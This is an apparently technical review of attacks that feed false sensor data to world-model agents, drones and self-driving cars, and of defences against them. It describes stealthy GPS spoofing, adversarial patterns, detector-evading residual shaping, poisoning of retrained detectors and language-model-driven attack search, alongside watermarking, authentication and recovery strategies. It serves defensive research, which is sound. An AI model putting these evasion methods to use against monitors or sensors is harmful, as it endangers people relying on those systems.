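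The umbrella also worked outdoors, but the developers tested consistency separately. In the trials with known tracking software, someone carried the drone along the ground towards the umbrella until the tracking box returned to its original size. The developers then used umbrellas without the consistency constraints on three commercial drones, and caught or crashed some of them. No experiment has yet shown the adapted umbrella defeating a defence on a drone in flight.

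### When the filter rejects the true sensor

Satellite positioning is easier to falsify in the real world than a camera image, because civilian signals carry no proof of origin. Self-driving cars compensate by combining satellite positions with data from other sensors. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) studied the positioning software of Baidu's Apollo self-driving system. Its Kalman filter predicts the car's position from inertial sensors, then corrects the prediction with satellite positions once a second and LiDAR positions five times a second. A chi-squared test screens out any reading too far from the prediction.

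This protects the car well most of the time. In a simulated drive without sensor noise, the best attack Shen and colleagues found moved the estimated position by less than 8 cm in ten seconds. The test let each false reading shift the estimate by only a few centimetres, and LiDAR corrected most of that shift before the next false reading arrived. In a recording of a real drive, however, an attack could cause an error of more than 2 m in 14% of ten-second periods.

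The difference came from moments when the software was unsure of its position. The filter weights each source according to its uncertainty. If the LiDAR position is unusually uncertain, the filter relies more on the satellite position, and a false satellite reading moves the estimate further. Eventually the estimate is so far from the true position that the chi-squared test rejects the correct LiDAR readings as outliers. The filter then follows the false satellite readings, and the error grows exponentially.

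An attacker cannot see the filter's uncertainty directly, but can look for signs of it in how the car moves. In FusionRipper, the attack by Shen and colleagues mentioned earlier, the attacker drives behind the car and sends a false signal with a small, constant offset. If the car starts to wander from the centre of its lane, the filter is probably giving the false signal more weight than usual, and the attacker then increases the offset. On the Apollo recording, this sent the car off the road within two minutes in 98% of attempts. Starting with the large offsets succeeded in only 10% of attempts, and keeping the small offset throughout succeeded in 14%.

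Across six recordings, at least 97% of attempts produced an error large enough to take the car off the road, and at least 91% produced one large enough to take it into the opposite lane. These figures use the best settings for each recording, which an attacker would not know in advance. With settings found beforehand, the rates were 84% and 81%. All the results come from replaying recorded sensor data, though allowing for the car's steering and for inaccurate spoofing changed the success rates by less than 4%.

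This attack is only partly model-consistent, because the satellite and LiDAR positions disagree by a steady amount during the waiting stage, which a cumulative test might detect. But the attacker only has to pass the check that the car actually runs, and that depends more on waiting than on precision.

### What consistency costs the attacker

The price of consistency varies widely between these experiments. In the table, damage is measured against an attack without the consistency requirement, where the researchers tested one:

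| Attack | Damage kept | Time | Knowledge and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusory attack (Franzmeyer and colleagues) | 66% to almost 100% | 10–20 hours of training instead of 6–12 | The task's dynamics, and practice against the agent |
| Perfect illusory attack (Franzmeyer and colleagues) | 16–96% | No training | The dynamics, the true starting state and the agent's actions |
| False camera frames (Bhosikar and colleagues) | No comparison | 0.46 seconds of computing per frame | The encoder's weights, the true scene and every frame the agent uses |
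| Adapted umbrella (*FlyTrap*) | All of it against PercepGuard, about 90% against VOGUES | No comparison | The tracker and the defence's other vision models |
| Gradual satellite spoofing (Shen and colleagues) | All of it | About 29 seconds instead of 8 | The car's position, and up to half a day of trials |

The damage depends on how much the task amplifies a small error. In CartPole, which is as unstable as the broomstick described earlier, the perfect illusory attack cut the average reward from 500 to 30, almost as much as an ordinary attack. In Hopper it cut the reward only from 958 to 679. Hopper always starts in nearly the same pose, so the real and simulated robots began in similar poses, and the difference between them may not have had time to grow in a 300-step episode.

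The Pendulum results show that requiring an attack to be consistent can reduce its damage less than limiting the size of its changes. The perfect attack kept 85% of the ordinary attack's damage, while the trained illusory attack kept 66%. The perfect attack could show the agent a completely different swing from the real one, as long as that swing was possible, whereas the trained attacker had to stay close to the truth at every step. A defence that checks only for large changes to individual observations might therefore push attackers towards small changes while missing large, coherent ones.

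The damage an attack gives up to avoid detection also matters less once the agent can respond to an alarm. When Franzmeyer and colleagues counted an attack as doing no damage in any episode where the detector fired, the ordinary attacks scored close to zero and the illusory attacks did the most damage on average. This scoring assumes that the agent has a safe response and that the alarm comes in time to use it.

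Time limits only attacks that must keep up with a live sensor. At 0.46 seconds per image, the standard attack on LeWorldModel would be too slow to alter every frame from a camera that records ten per second. But a shortened version took 0.10 seconds and moved the block's apparent position to the false side in 70% of scenes, compared with 73% for the standard attack. The attacker can also skip any frame that the agent does not encode. If the agent computes surprise on every frame, instead of only when it replans, it gets more evidence and the attacker has more frames to alter.

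The attacker's greatest difficulty seems to be learning enough about the target system, and this is also the difficulty that defenders can influence most. The attacks on the encoder and on VOGUES both used the weights of the models they targeted. The umbrella patterns transferred poorly between trackers. They were scored by the share of video frames in which the box shrank enough, averaged over several thresholds. A pattern optimised for one tracker and the full approach scored 54% on that tracker but about 4% on average on the others. A pattern that looked more like a person transferred better, at 13%, but could not pull the drone in as far. Satellite spoofing is the exception, because the attacker learned what mattered by watching the car and needed no access to the filter's code.

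Automated search could reduce the skill and effort that these attacks require. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose attack settings, try them on an agent in simulation and refine them from the results. The search begins with settings that worked on similar tasks. On 26 Atari games played by DreamerV3, it found attacks that cut rewards by 1.03 on a normalised scale, against 0.45 for random search. It also found damaging attacks on three other world-model agents. *WMAttack* tests the agent as a whole. A complementary benchmark, *ARB4WM* (2026), is designed to isolate which internal component fails.

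Guo and colleagues scored each attack by lost reward and unstable actions, with deductions for running time and inconsistent results. The score does not include whether an attack is detected, so their attacks may be as easy to detect as the ordinary ones that PEDM caught almost every time. To test an alarm, a designer would have to add a penalty for triggering it, so that the search looks for the most harmful attack that the alarm misses. That attack may be very different from the most harmful one overall.

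## Which further checks can an attacker not satisfy so easily?

A residual compares a reading with a prediction, and an attacker who falsifies enough readings in a row influences both. The comparison becomes useful again if there is some part of it that the attacker cannot control or does not know. A designer can add a sensor the attacker cannot reach, secret random movements, or digital tags the attacker cannot forge. It also helps to check for unnatural patterns in the residuals or in the agent's commands, which an attacker can leave even while keeping every residual small.

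### Sensors that an attacker has to falsify together

Suppose the lane robot has a second position sensor, as accurate as the first, which the attacker cannot alter. On clean data, the difference between the two readings has a standard deviation of 0.14 m. If the attacker makes the first reading drift by 2 cm per step, the average difference passes three standard deviations after about two seconds and keeps growing. The one-step residual for the same drift averages only 4 cm, because the Kalman filter follows the false readings. Averaging the difference over ten seconds would reveal even a constant offset of 5 cm, as long as neither sensor has a calibration error of that size.

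To pass a check that compares two sensors, an attacker has to shift both readings by the same amount at the same time. This is hardest when the sensors work on different physical principles. For example, an attacker would need a radio transmitter to fake a satellite position and precisely timed laser pulses to make a matching change to a LiDAR scan.

If two sensors disagree, the disagreement does not show which one is false. If one of three position sensors is false, the defender can identify it because the other two agree. *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* (Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues) cites the general rule for systems without noise that, to identify q falsified sensors, the defender must still be able to work out the system's state after removing any 2q sensors. If all the sensors measure the same thing, protecting against each additional falsified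 sensor therefore requires two more sensors.

It also matters what each sensor reading is compared with. In the satellite spoofing attack on Apollo, false satellite positions had already shifted the software's position estimate, so the software rejected true LiDAR positions when it compared them with that estimate. Comparing the LiDAR position directly with the satellite position would avoid this.

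### When sensors share a weakness

If an attacker has a 10% chance of falsifying each of two sensors, and the two attempts are independent, both succeed 1% of the time. If the same trick works on both sensors, the chance is still 10%, so the second sensor adds no protection.

Two satellite receivers on the same car would pick up the same counterfeit signal. Two cameras that feed the same encoder may be vulnerable to the same printed pattern. Sensors that have nothing in common physically may still send their readings over one network, where an attacker can alter them all.

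Reports from other vehicles have a similar problem. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026) describes Sybil attacks, in which one attacker invents many vehicle identities. Ten cars that seem to report the same hazard may be a single transmitter. A designer should therefore count the separate routes an attacker would need, rather than the sensors or reporting vehicles.

### Secret variations in the agent's actions

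The lane robot shows why checking residuals can completely fail to detect a replay attack. The robot steers back by its full estimated distance from the centre, so it always predicts that the next reading will be zero. The residual therefore equals the reading. If an attacker replays an old recording with normal residuals, the robot gets those same residuals again, even if it is leaving the road.

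*Active Detection against Replay Attack*, by Liu, Mo and Johansson, gives the general condition for a linear system. Let L be the steering rule, which multiplies the estimated state to give the action, and let K be the filter's gain. A replay eventually causes no more alarms than normal operation if repeated multiplication by (A + BL)(I − KC) shrinks every vector to zero. What happened before the replay began then gradually stops affecting the agent's estimate. For the lane robot the expression is (1 − 1)(1 − 0.5) = 0, so the effect disappears at once.

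Physical watermarking adds a small secret random amount φ to every action. The robot knows φ, so it now predicts a reading of φ instead of zero. A genuine reading includes the extra movement, and the residual stays as it was. A replayed reading comes from a time when the robot added a different amount, φ′:

replayed reading = φ′ + r′

residual = r′ + φ′ − φ

Here r′ is the residual from the time of the recording. The two random amounts are unrelated, so they do not cancel. If the watermark has variance g, the variance of the residual rises from 0.02 to 0.02 + 2g. If the watermark's standard deviation is 10 cm, g is 0.01 m² and the average of q doubles from 1 to 2.

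The defender can also check whether the residuals are correlated with earlier values of the watermark, as *Covariance-Robust Dynamic Watermarking* (2020) describes. They are correlated during a replay because each residual contains −φ. A sensor that has become noisier also raises q but does not produce this correlation, so the test helps to separate attacks from faults.

### The price of a watermark

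Random steering makes the robot less accurate. The standard deviation of its distance from the centre of the lane is 10 cm without a watermark, 11 cm with a 5 cm watermark and 14 cm with a 10 cm watermark. With the 10 cm watermark, a replay pushes the running sum of q three standard deviations above normal after about 18 readings, or 1.8 seconds. With the 5 cm watermark, detection takes about 29 seconds.

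The extra position variance and the rise in q are both proportional to the watermark's variance. Liu and colleagues report the same proportionality between detection and control cost, a combined measure of error and effort, for linear systems in general. A designer can therefore calculate the watermark that gives the strongest signal for a given loss of performance. The loss can be large. In simulating a system of four water tanks, Weerakkody and colleagues considered watermarks that raised the control cost by 10% to 100%.

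An alternative is to pass each sensor's readings through a secret filter, which the controller reverses on arrival. The two sides change the filter's settings from time to time, so an old recording comes out distorted if an attacker replays it. According to Liu and colleagues, this does not affect control as long as the two filters stay synchronised. However, it protects only the data link. If an attacker feeds a false signal into the sensor itself, that signal passes through the filter like any other.

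### Attackers who can reproduce the watermark

Watermarking fails against an attacker who can read the robot's final steering commands and feed them to a simulated robot, as in the statistical duplicate described earlier. The commands already contain φ, so the simulated readings show the right response at the right time. Weerakkody and colleagues therefore recommend keeping at least some of the commands secret, for example by encrypting them. Encryption cannot hide the robot's movements, so someone watching could estimate them after they happen.

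The random numbers must also be unpredictable. Weerakkody and colleagues describe an insider who estimates past watermarks from recorded inputs and outputs, uses them to work out the settings of a simple random-number generator, and predicts every future watermark.

Some attackers can pass a watermark check without knowing the watermark. On the domed road, the attacker subtracts a growing offset from genuine readings, which already contain the robot's response to φ. *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017) acknowledges that such an additive bias preserves the watermark. Watermarking works best against attackers who replace the readings entirely without knowing what the agent is doing.

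The false camera frames on Push-T are partly additive in this sense, because they show the agent's movements correctly. Small random pushes on the real block could still test whether the misplaced block in the image responds plausibly.

Weerakkody and colleagues propose a "moving target" to catch additive attacks. The designer attaches extra components whose behaviour depends on the state of the system and on secret settings that keep changing, and adds sensors to measure them. An attacker who disturbs the main system also disturbs these components, but cannot calculate the effect and so cannot hide it. In the water-tank simulation, an attacker who knew the secret settings could add 5 volts to the control input and change the water levels considerably without detection. An attacker who knew only the settings' statistical distribution was detected when adding just 0.2 volts, even with a false-alarm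 probability of one in ten million. The method requires extra hardware, which Weerakkody and colleagues had not yet built.

### A watermark checked by a learned model

Most research on watermarking assumes known linear dynamics. *DynaMark* (2025), which covers industrial machine tools, warns that fixed watermarks designed on that assumption work less well on nonlinear or changing machines. Few studies have tested watermarking with learned models. The clearest example is *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026).

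In the simulation, a robot arm reaches for a target while avoiding a moving human arm. A trained policy, rather than a planner, chooses the robot arm's movements 30 times a second. An encoder compresses each camera image, including depth, into a latent state of 64 numbers, and a second network predicts the next four latent states from the current one and the watermarked commands. Another policy adjusts the strength of the watermark, up to a standard deviation of 0.3 on a command scale from −1 to 1. The attacker replaces the live images with a recording that began in a matching situation, so the switch causes no obvious jump.

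The detector keeps a running probability that a replay is under way and raises an alarm when this gets high enough. It caught 29 of 30 replays, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds. In the remaining episode, it had raised an alarm before the replay began. It raised false alarms in 6 of 30 clean episodes. With so few episodes, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 39%, and even 8% would overwhelm an operator with false alarms if attacks are rare.

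Without the watermark, the detector caught none of the replays and raised no false alarms, but its design probably guaranteed this result. The detector compares how well the residuals fit a replay and clean operation, which it models as differing only by the variance that the watermark adds. With no watermark, the two models are identical, so the estimated probability of a replay would stay at its starting value of 1% whatever the residuals were. The result therefore doesn't show that the watermark was essential, since a different detector might have found other evidence of a replay.

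The arm also had readings of its own joint positions that the attacker could not alter. Comparing these with the arm's pose in the camera image might have exposed the replay without a watermark and without reducing the arm's accuracy. Parameshwaran and colleagues did not test this.

### Authenticating some of the readings

A sensor can attach a message authentication code to each reading. The code is a short tag that the sensor calculates from the reading and a secret key, and the agent rejects any reading whose tag does not match. An attacker on the network who lacks the key cannot produce a valid tag for a false reading. But tags take up space and computing time. In the basic version of the network that many cars use, each message carries only 64 bits of data, so adding a tag to every message may not be feasible.

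Authenticating only some of the readings still limits an attacker. Normally the lane robot's attacker can add 0.2 m to the position error at every step. If every tenth reading is authentic, the whole accumulated error appears in the residual at that reading, so it has to be below the alarm threshold of 0.42 m by then. Ignoring noise, an attacker who knows the schedule can let the error grow for five steps, to a peak of about 1.2 m, but must then shrink it over the next four. An attacker who does not know the schedule has to keep the error below about 0.4 m at all times.

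In *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jovanov and Pajic prove that this holds for linear systems in general. Even if the attacker controls every sensor and knows the schedule, an attack that stays hidden can cause only a limited error, provided that the gaps between authenticated blocks have a maximum length and all the readings in each block are authentic for f steps in a row. It is enough for f to equal the smaller of two numbers:

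- the number of consecutive readings that the defender needs to work out the full state
- the number of independent ways in which an error can persist or grow by itself (the eigenvalues of A with a size of at least 1)

For the lane robot, both numbers are 1. If the attacker does not know the schedule, one authentic step per block is always enough. A designer may also need fewer authenticated readings if the attacker cannot reach some of the sensors.

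A limited error can still be dangerous, so Jovanov and Pajic also calculated how large it could become. In one simulation, a vehicle measured its position and speed 100 times a second, and they set the largest acceptable errors at about 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s. With no authentication, an attacker could exceed the combined limit in four steps. Authenticating one reading in 30 kept the error within the limit, but authenticating one in 35 did not. These figures assume the attacker will not raise the chance of an alarm by more than 0.1 percentage points. An attacker who accepted a greater risk of detection could do more damage.

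The proof does not cover neural networks, but LeWorldModel may show a similar effect. A single false frame among true ones was easy to detect, so a single true frame among false ones should also look like a sudden jump, although Bhosikar and colleagues did not test this.

Authentication shows where a reading came from but not whether it is true. Weerakkody and colleagues give the example of someone who heats the air around a temperature sensor, which then reports the false temperature with a valid tag. A camera that tags its frames would prevent later changes to the pixels, but it would still record the printed umbrella that draws a drone closer. Similarly, Medam points out that a compromised car with valid credentials can sign false reports to other vehicles.

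### Residuals that are small but too regular

An attacker who keeps each residual just below the threshold tends to leave a pattern in the residuals. The two randomness tests from Bonczek and colleagues, described earlier, check for residuals that lean to one side and for sequences that rise and fall too regularly. They simulated a wheeled robot to try out the tests. Each test used the last 100 residuals and was set to fire on 5% of clean steps. When an attack pushed the speed residuals to one side, the first test fired on 99.8% of steps. When the residuals repeatedly rose three times and then fell once, the second test fired on every step. In both cases, two conventional detectors, including a CUSUM, fired at or below their normal rate of 5%.

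They also spoofed the heading sensor of a real ground robot. Both kinds of attack steered the robot into a forbidden area without raising the conventional detector's alarm rate, but each raised the alarm rate of the matching randomness test.

An attacker who knows about the tests can avoid triggering the first one by keeping the positive residuals' share of the total rank at about half. Suppose the attacker makes a share β of the residuals large and positive, and the rest tiny and negative. The tiny residuals have the lowest ranks, so they account for about (1 − β)² of the total, which equals one half when β = 0.29. The attacker can therefore push the residual up to the threshold on 29% of steps. For the lane robot, this reduces the drift from 21 cm to about 6 cm per step, so moving it 2 m takes 3.3 seconds instead of 0.9.

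Such a sequence would still be unusual, because clean residuals rarely come so close to the threshold. A test that compared the whole distribution of residuals with that of clean residuals would detect it. But any such test uses only the residuals, so it cannot detect an attacker who matches the full joint distribution of clean residuals. The statistical duplicate can match it exactly, and the attack on the domed road comes very close.

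Randomness tests are also harder to use with a learned model, because its ordinary errors are not random. The real quadcopter's vertical speed always lagged behind the forecast, so most residuals probably had the same sign even when there was no attack, and the first test would have raised constant false alarms. A designer could subtract the usual error first, but would have to know how that error changes from one situation to another.

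### Monitoring the commands

False readings usually can't push a robot off course without making it issue unusual commands. Under the attack that holds every residual at 0.40 m, the lane robot's steering commands add up to 2 m over ten steps, whereas in normal operation their sum has a standard deviation of 0.22 m. In this simple case, each command is minus half of the residual, so the commands contain the same evidence as the signed residuals. In a more complex system, a designer can ask which commands are compatible with safe operation.

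Escudero, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets*, turned this into an alarm for linear systems. They start with every state the system can reach while it remains safe and the attacker keeps the residual below the threshold. They then calculate an ellipsoid that contains every command the controller could issue in those states. A command outside the ellipsoid means a hidden attack is driving the system towards a dangerous state. The check needs no extra sensors and does not disturb the system, and they demonstrated it on a simulated three-tank system.

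A command outside the ellipsoid raises the alarm, but a command inside it does not prove that the system is safe, because the ellipsoid is larger than the exact set of safe commands. The calculation also leaves out random disturbances, so a strong gust of wind could cause an unusual command without any attack.

An attacker who matches the full distribution of the readings also passes this check, because the controller calculates its commands from those readings. On the domed road, for example, the robot slides out of its lane while its steering commands stay normal. For a planning agent, the normal range of commands may also be too wide to reveal an attack. Escudero and colleagues assume a controller with fixed linear equations, whereas a planner's commands depend on its goal and on a random search.

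## What should the agent do when the alarm sounds?

After an alarm, an agent can stop, hand control to a person, act on its model's predictions instead of the suspect readings, or update the model to fit the readings. Acting on the predictions makes sense if the readings are false, while updating the model makes sense if they are true and the world has changed. A large prediction error does not distinguish between these cases, so the agent may choose the wrong response.

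### Stopping or handing over

Stopping is a natural default because it requires no diagnosis, but the agent loses time at every false alarm. If the lane robot stopped for a minute at each of its roughly 778 false alarms per eight-hour shift, the stops would add up to about 13 hours.

Stopping can also be dangerous. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022) points out that a drone that lands whenever it detects an attack may come down somewhere hazardous or fall into the attackers' hands. Human help doesn't always work either. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a Waymo car that got stuck near traffic cones that weren't blocking the road. It called remote operators twice, which made things worse, and a road crew eventually had to come.

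### Acting on predicted states

Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, tested agents that carry on without the suspect input. Most of the agents used DreamerV3 and drove in a simulator called CARLA. With a single camera, the method works like this:

1. The world model compresses each image and rebuilds it, and the agent measures how much the two versions differ.
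2. If the difference is more than five standard deviations from its normal average, the agent rejects the image and chooses its action from the state that the world model predicted.
3. The agent continues from its own predictions until an image passes the test.
4. It then accepts that image and resets its internal context to match, because its predictions may have drifted in the meantime.

The researchers corrupted images with random noise, glare, jitter, colour fringes or blocked regions. In a four-lane driving task, the agent that rejected images scored higher under all five kinds of corruption than an unmodified agent, one with a standard noise filter and one with a world model designed to ignore noise. Corrupting more of the frames generally did more harm than corrupting each frame more severely.

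This test compares an image with its own reconstruction, without using earlier images, so a clear picture of a car in the wrong place could pass. It therefore does not measure surprise as defined here, despite the study's title. Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried a score closer to the residual, the KL divergence between the latent state's distributions before and after the model receives the image. With 75% of frames corrupted, agents using this score averaged between 72 and 276 points, depending on the type of corruption. Agents using a classifier trained to detect random noise scored 572 on that noise, but −466 on jitter and −578 on glare. The scores varied widely, but surprise seems to work better than the classifier on corruption that nobody anticipated.

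They also applied the rejection method to Cosmos, a world model that generates video. When they corrupted 75% of a clip of a robot pouring a drink, rejecting bad frames raised the quality score of the generated video from 0.755 to 0.810. The score measures how good the predictions look, not whether a robot could safely act on them.

An agent with several sensors can ignore some and act on the rest. It computes the surprise that each sensor causes alone, then switches sensors off one at a time, starting with the most surprising, and acts on whichever combination gives the least surprise. Sensors were hidden at random during training so that a missing one would not itself cause surprise. In tests where at least one sensor always worked, the method kept CARLA agents driving well with up to five failed sensors, and it also helped in three navigation tasks with three cameras each.

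All of these tests used noise rather than attacks. If an attacker's false readings fit the model's expectations better than the true ones, an agent that minimises surprise could switch off the accurate sensor. In the satellite attack on Apollo, the filter similarly rejected correct LiDAR positions.

### How long predictions stay safe

Without observations, the agent makes each prediction from the previous one, including its errors. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives a limit on how far these errors can grow. Let ε be the largest error the model makes in one step, and let L be the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference between two starting states. After K steps from a correct starting state,

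error ≤ ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1))

For the lane robot, L is the same as A. Suppose the robot rejects all its position readings and has to stay within 1 m of the centre. Even a perfect model cannot predict random disturbances. On the flat road, the standard deviation of its position after n steps without readings is

√(0.005 × (n + 1)) metres

Three standard deviations reach 1 m after about 21 steps, or two seconds. The other two roads give very different results:

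| Road | Largest total from errors of 1 cm per step, after 20 steps | Time until three standard deviations reach 1 m, with a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls the robot towards the centre (A = 0.9) | 9 cm | Never |
| Flat (A = 1) | 20 cm | 2.1 s |
| Domed (A = 1.1) | 57 cm | 0.8 s |

A small, consistent model error shortens these times. On the flat road, an error of 1 cm per step, always in the same direction, reduces the safe time from 2.1 to 1.5 seconds. If readings were arriving normally, the filter would limit the effect of that error to about 2 cm.

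The one-step residual is therefore a poor guide to how long an agent can act on predictions. *SmallWorlds* (2025) describes a model whose error was fairly low in short forecasts but grew exponentially in long ones, while the errors of three other models grew much less. The network's design also affects how errors grow. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), errors exploded in 16 of 18 test setups without layer normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network on a stable scale, and adding it prevented the explosions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that long forecasts are especially fragile when objects make contact, and that no known remedy eliminates the problem.

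A designer can measure the safe time by hiding observations in clean recordings and checking how fast the prediction error grows. *SkyJEPA* (2026), which covers quadcopters, divides this error by the error of the same model when it receives the true past states. A ratio well above 1 means the model's earlier mistakes are causing much of the error.

Predictions also need a trustworthy starting point. Dash and colleagues found that slow attacks on GPS could go undetected for 15 to 18 seconds on their drones and ground vehicles, by which time the estimated position was already wrong. Their recovery system, DeLorean, returns to a state recorded before the attack and predicts forward using the commands sent since then. This removes the false data but requires predicting over a longer period. If the lane robot predicted its position from a state 15 seconds old without using any newer observations,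 that position would have a standard deviation of 0.87 m.

### Rejecting only the false sensor

An agent can usually keep going for longer if it works out which sensors are giving false readings and keeps using the others. Dash and colleagues showed this with a drone whose GPS and accelerometer readings they altered in software. A recovery method that ignored every sensor made the drone climb to 18 m instead of 10 m, and later landed it 15 m from its destination. Their own method, DeLorean, ignored only the GPS and accelerometer. It kept the drone within 1.5 m of its planned path during take-off and landed it in the right place.

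In simulated missions with one false sensor, DeLorean added 2.4% to the journey time, compared with 14.5% for the method that ignored every sensor. When all five types of sensor were false, the two methods performed identically, completing 82% of missions.

In *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, Andersson and Dán (2026) simulated a cart that balances a pole using a wheel encoder, a camera and a motion sensor. One controller ignored all three sensors after an alarm and acted on predictions. In the longer attacks it dropped the pole in every run, even though they told it when each attack ended. This fits the domed-road calculation, because a balanced pole also magnifies small errors.

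Their own method failed much less often. It looks at which parts of the state estimate cause alarms, uses this to estimate the probability that each sensor is under attack, and switches off the sensors that are likely to be. When the estimates are inconclusive, it can push the cart in a way that makes the readings depend on whether a particular sensor is false. In one test, the attack on the encoder ended while another on the motion sensor continued. The version that used pushes was quicker to identify the encoder as trustworthy again.

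### Retraining after an alarm

If the readings are true and the world has changed, an agent that ignores them will perform worse. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) extended their earlier DreamerV3 detector so that an alarm makes the agent retrain both its world model and its policy. The alarm sounds when the forecast error for either observations or rewards moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average. The agent retrains only on data from after the alarm, since older data may reflect different dynamics, and stops when the errors, the reward and several internal measures have settled.

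They tested this on three robots:

- A simulated two-legged figure lost half the gear ratio of a random joint and began to fall. It was walking again within about two minutes of simulated time, though it still tripped occasionally.
- A simulated four-legged robot had the speed of one hind leg cut to a third. It regained a stable walk after four minutes on average over nine runs. In a further run that they show, it never recovered.
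- A real model car, trained in simulation, crashed when it first drove on a real track. Its driving stabilised after about eight minutes, and it took roughly half an hour to match its rewards in simulation.

They then put socks on the car's rear wheels to make them slip. The average prediction error barely changed, but the error in the car's rate of turn rose clearly. The car learned to drive more slowly.

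In all these cases, learning from the new readings was the right response. But the agent could learn only by continuing to make mistakes, which Domberg and Schildbach consider a critical safety concern for real robots.

### Learning a false world as normal

The same agent might learn to accept an attack. In the earlier example, someone adds 1 m/s to a robot's speed reading but leaves its position reading alone. If the agent retrains after the alarm, its model could learn that the robot always moves 10 cm less per step than its speed reading implies. The residual would return to normal, the agent would conclude that it had adapted, and an accurate speed reading would now look wrong. Discarding older data would make this worse, because that data shows how the sensors used to agree.

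This is an inference, because Domberg and Schildbach did not test falsified readings. The closest direct test is in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020). The detector was an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds recent sensor readings, and its operators retrained it regularly on new data from a small water-treatment plant. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector controlled one water-level sensor and gradually shifted its readings, trying to make the detector accept a false level that could cause a tank to overflow or run dry.

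All seven planned attacks succeeded against a detector that examined two readings at a time, and four needed only one batch of poisoned data. Six still succeeded when the detector examined sequences of 10 to 30 readings, though most needed more batches. A lower alarm threshold also helped the defender. These attackers had to avoid alarms because the detector retrained only on data that had not caused one. An agent that retrains in response to alarms removes that obstacle, so it may be easier to poison.

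Excluding all suspicious data would prevent the agent from learning about real changes. *EWAM* (Zhou and Miao, 2026), which controls a robot arm, instead keeps the large pretrained model fixed and trains only small added layers, using only attempts that meet standards for safety, task success, grip force, smoothness, distance and time. This should filter out clumsy movements, but an attacker who can falsify the readings used to check these standards might still get bad data through. An agent could also keep a frozen copy of its original model, whose prediction error would stay high after the updated model had learned to predict the falsified observations.

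### When the attacker wants an alarm

Some attackers have no reason to avoid detection. A business rival may just want a robotaxi to stop working, and a vehicle stopped outside a fire station could block fire engines. Such an attacker can trigger the alarm by sending readings so absurd that any detector would catch them.

Wan and colleagues showed how easily cautious software can be exploited. They searched for ordinary objects, such as cardboard boxes and parked bicycles, that would make self-driving software stop or give up a manoeuvre when a sensible driver would continue. They found nine weaknesses in three planners from the driving systems Apollo and Autoware. Seven caused a permanent stop, one prevented the car from reaching its destination in another way, and one caused an emergency stop.

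In one case, Apollo assumed that the car was 2.11 m wide and kept a 0.4 m gap from objects on each side. Boxes just outside both edges of a 2.8 m lane would leave only 2 m between these gaps, so the software would treat the lane as blocked even though the car could drive through. The objects were real and these planners used hand-written rules, so this was not a test of residual alarms. But the same kind of search could look for the smallest falsification that makes a planning agent stop.

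An attacker may also want the agent to reject a particular sensor. For example, if a car checks its satellite position against its camera, an attacker could dazzle the camera until the car ignores it, then falsify the satellite position when the car has nothing left to check it against. After rejecting a sensor, the agent should therefore trust the remaining sensors less and keep testing whether it can use the rejected one again.

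### Choosing a response

Some responses take too long. The lane robot can act on predictions for about two seconds, but the model car needed eight minutes of retraining to drive steadily. Retraining therefore has to wait until the agent is safe. Even stopping may take too long. A car braking at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s needs four seconds to stop. If its predictions are reliable for only two seconds, it should drive no faster than 10 m/s whenever it might have to stop without sensors. *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes three linked subsystems that must keep a temperature above a safe minimum. Two recovered from an attack in about 0.01 seconds, but the third took 0.14 seconds and the temperature fell below the minimum.

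If there is time to stop, the decision depends on cost. Let p be the chance that the alarm is genuine, H the harm from carrying on under attack and S the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile if

p H > S

If only 2% of alarms are genuine, the harm has to be more than 50 times the loss caused by stopping to justify stopping. A robot moving towards a person easily meets this condition, but a slow delivery robot on an empty pavement may not. The formula also assumes that stopping prevents the harm, which is wrong if the attacker wants the agent to stop.

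The agent can try less disruptive responses first. Zhou and Miao's robot arm continues normally when its anomaly score is below 0.3, replans cautiously between 0.3 and 0.7, and returns to an earlier stable state above 0.7. The consequences of stopping also affect how much risk the agent should take during retraining. Domberg and Schildbach suggest that a damaged inspection robot in a factory need only adapt enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic, whereas a stranded rover on another planet has to keep trying.

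When the agent cannot tell which readings are true, it can look for an action that is safe in every state that remains plausible. Suppose one sensor places the lane robot at the centre and another places it 1 m to the left. Moving 0.5 m to the right leaves it within 0.5 m of the centre in both cases, apart from noise. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) studies how to calculate safe actions when an attack leaves several possible states, and finds that faster calculations lead to more cautious actions. If the sensors disagree by more than the width of the lane, there may be no steering command that is safe in both cases, and the robot has to slow down or stop.
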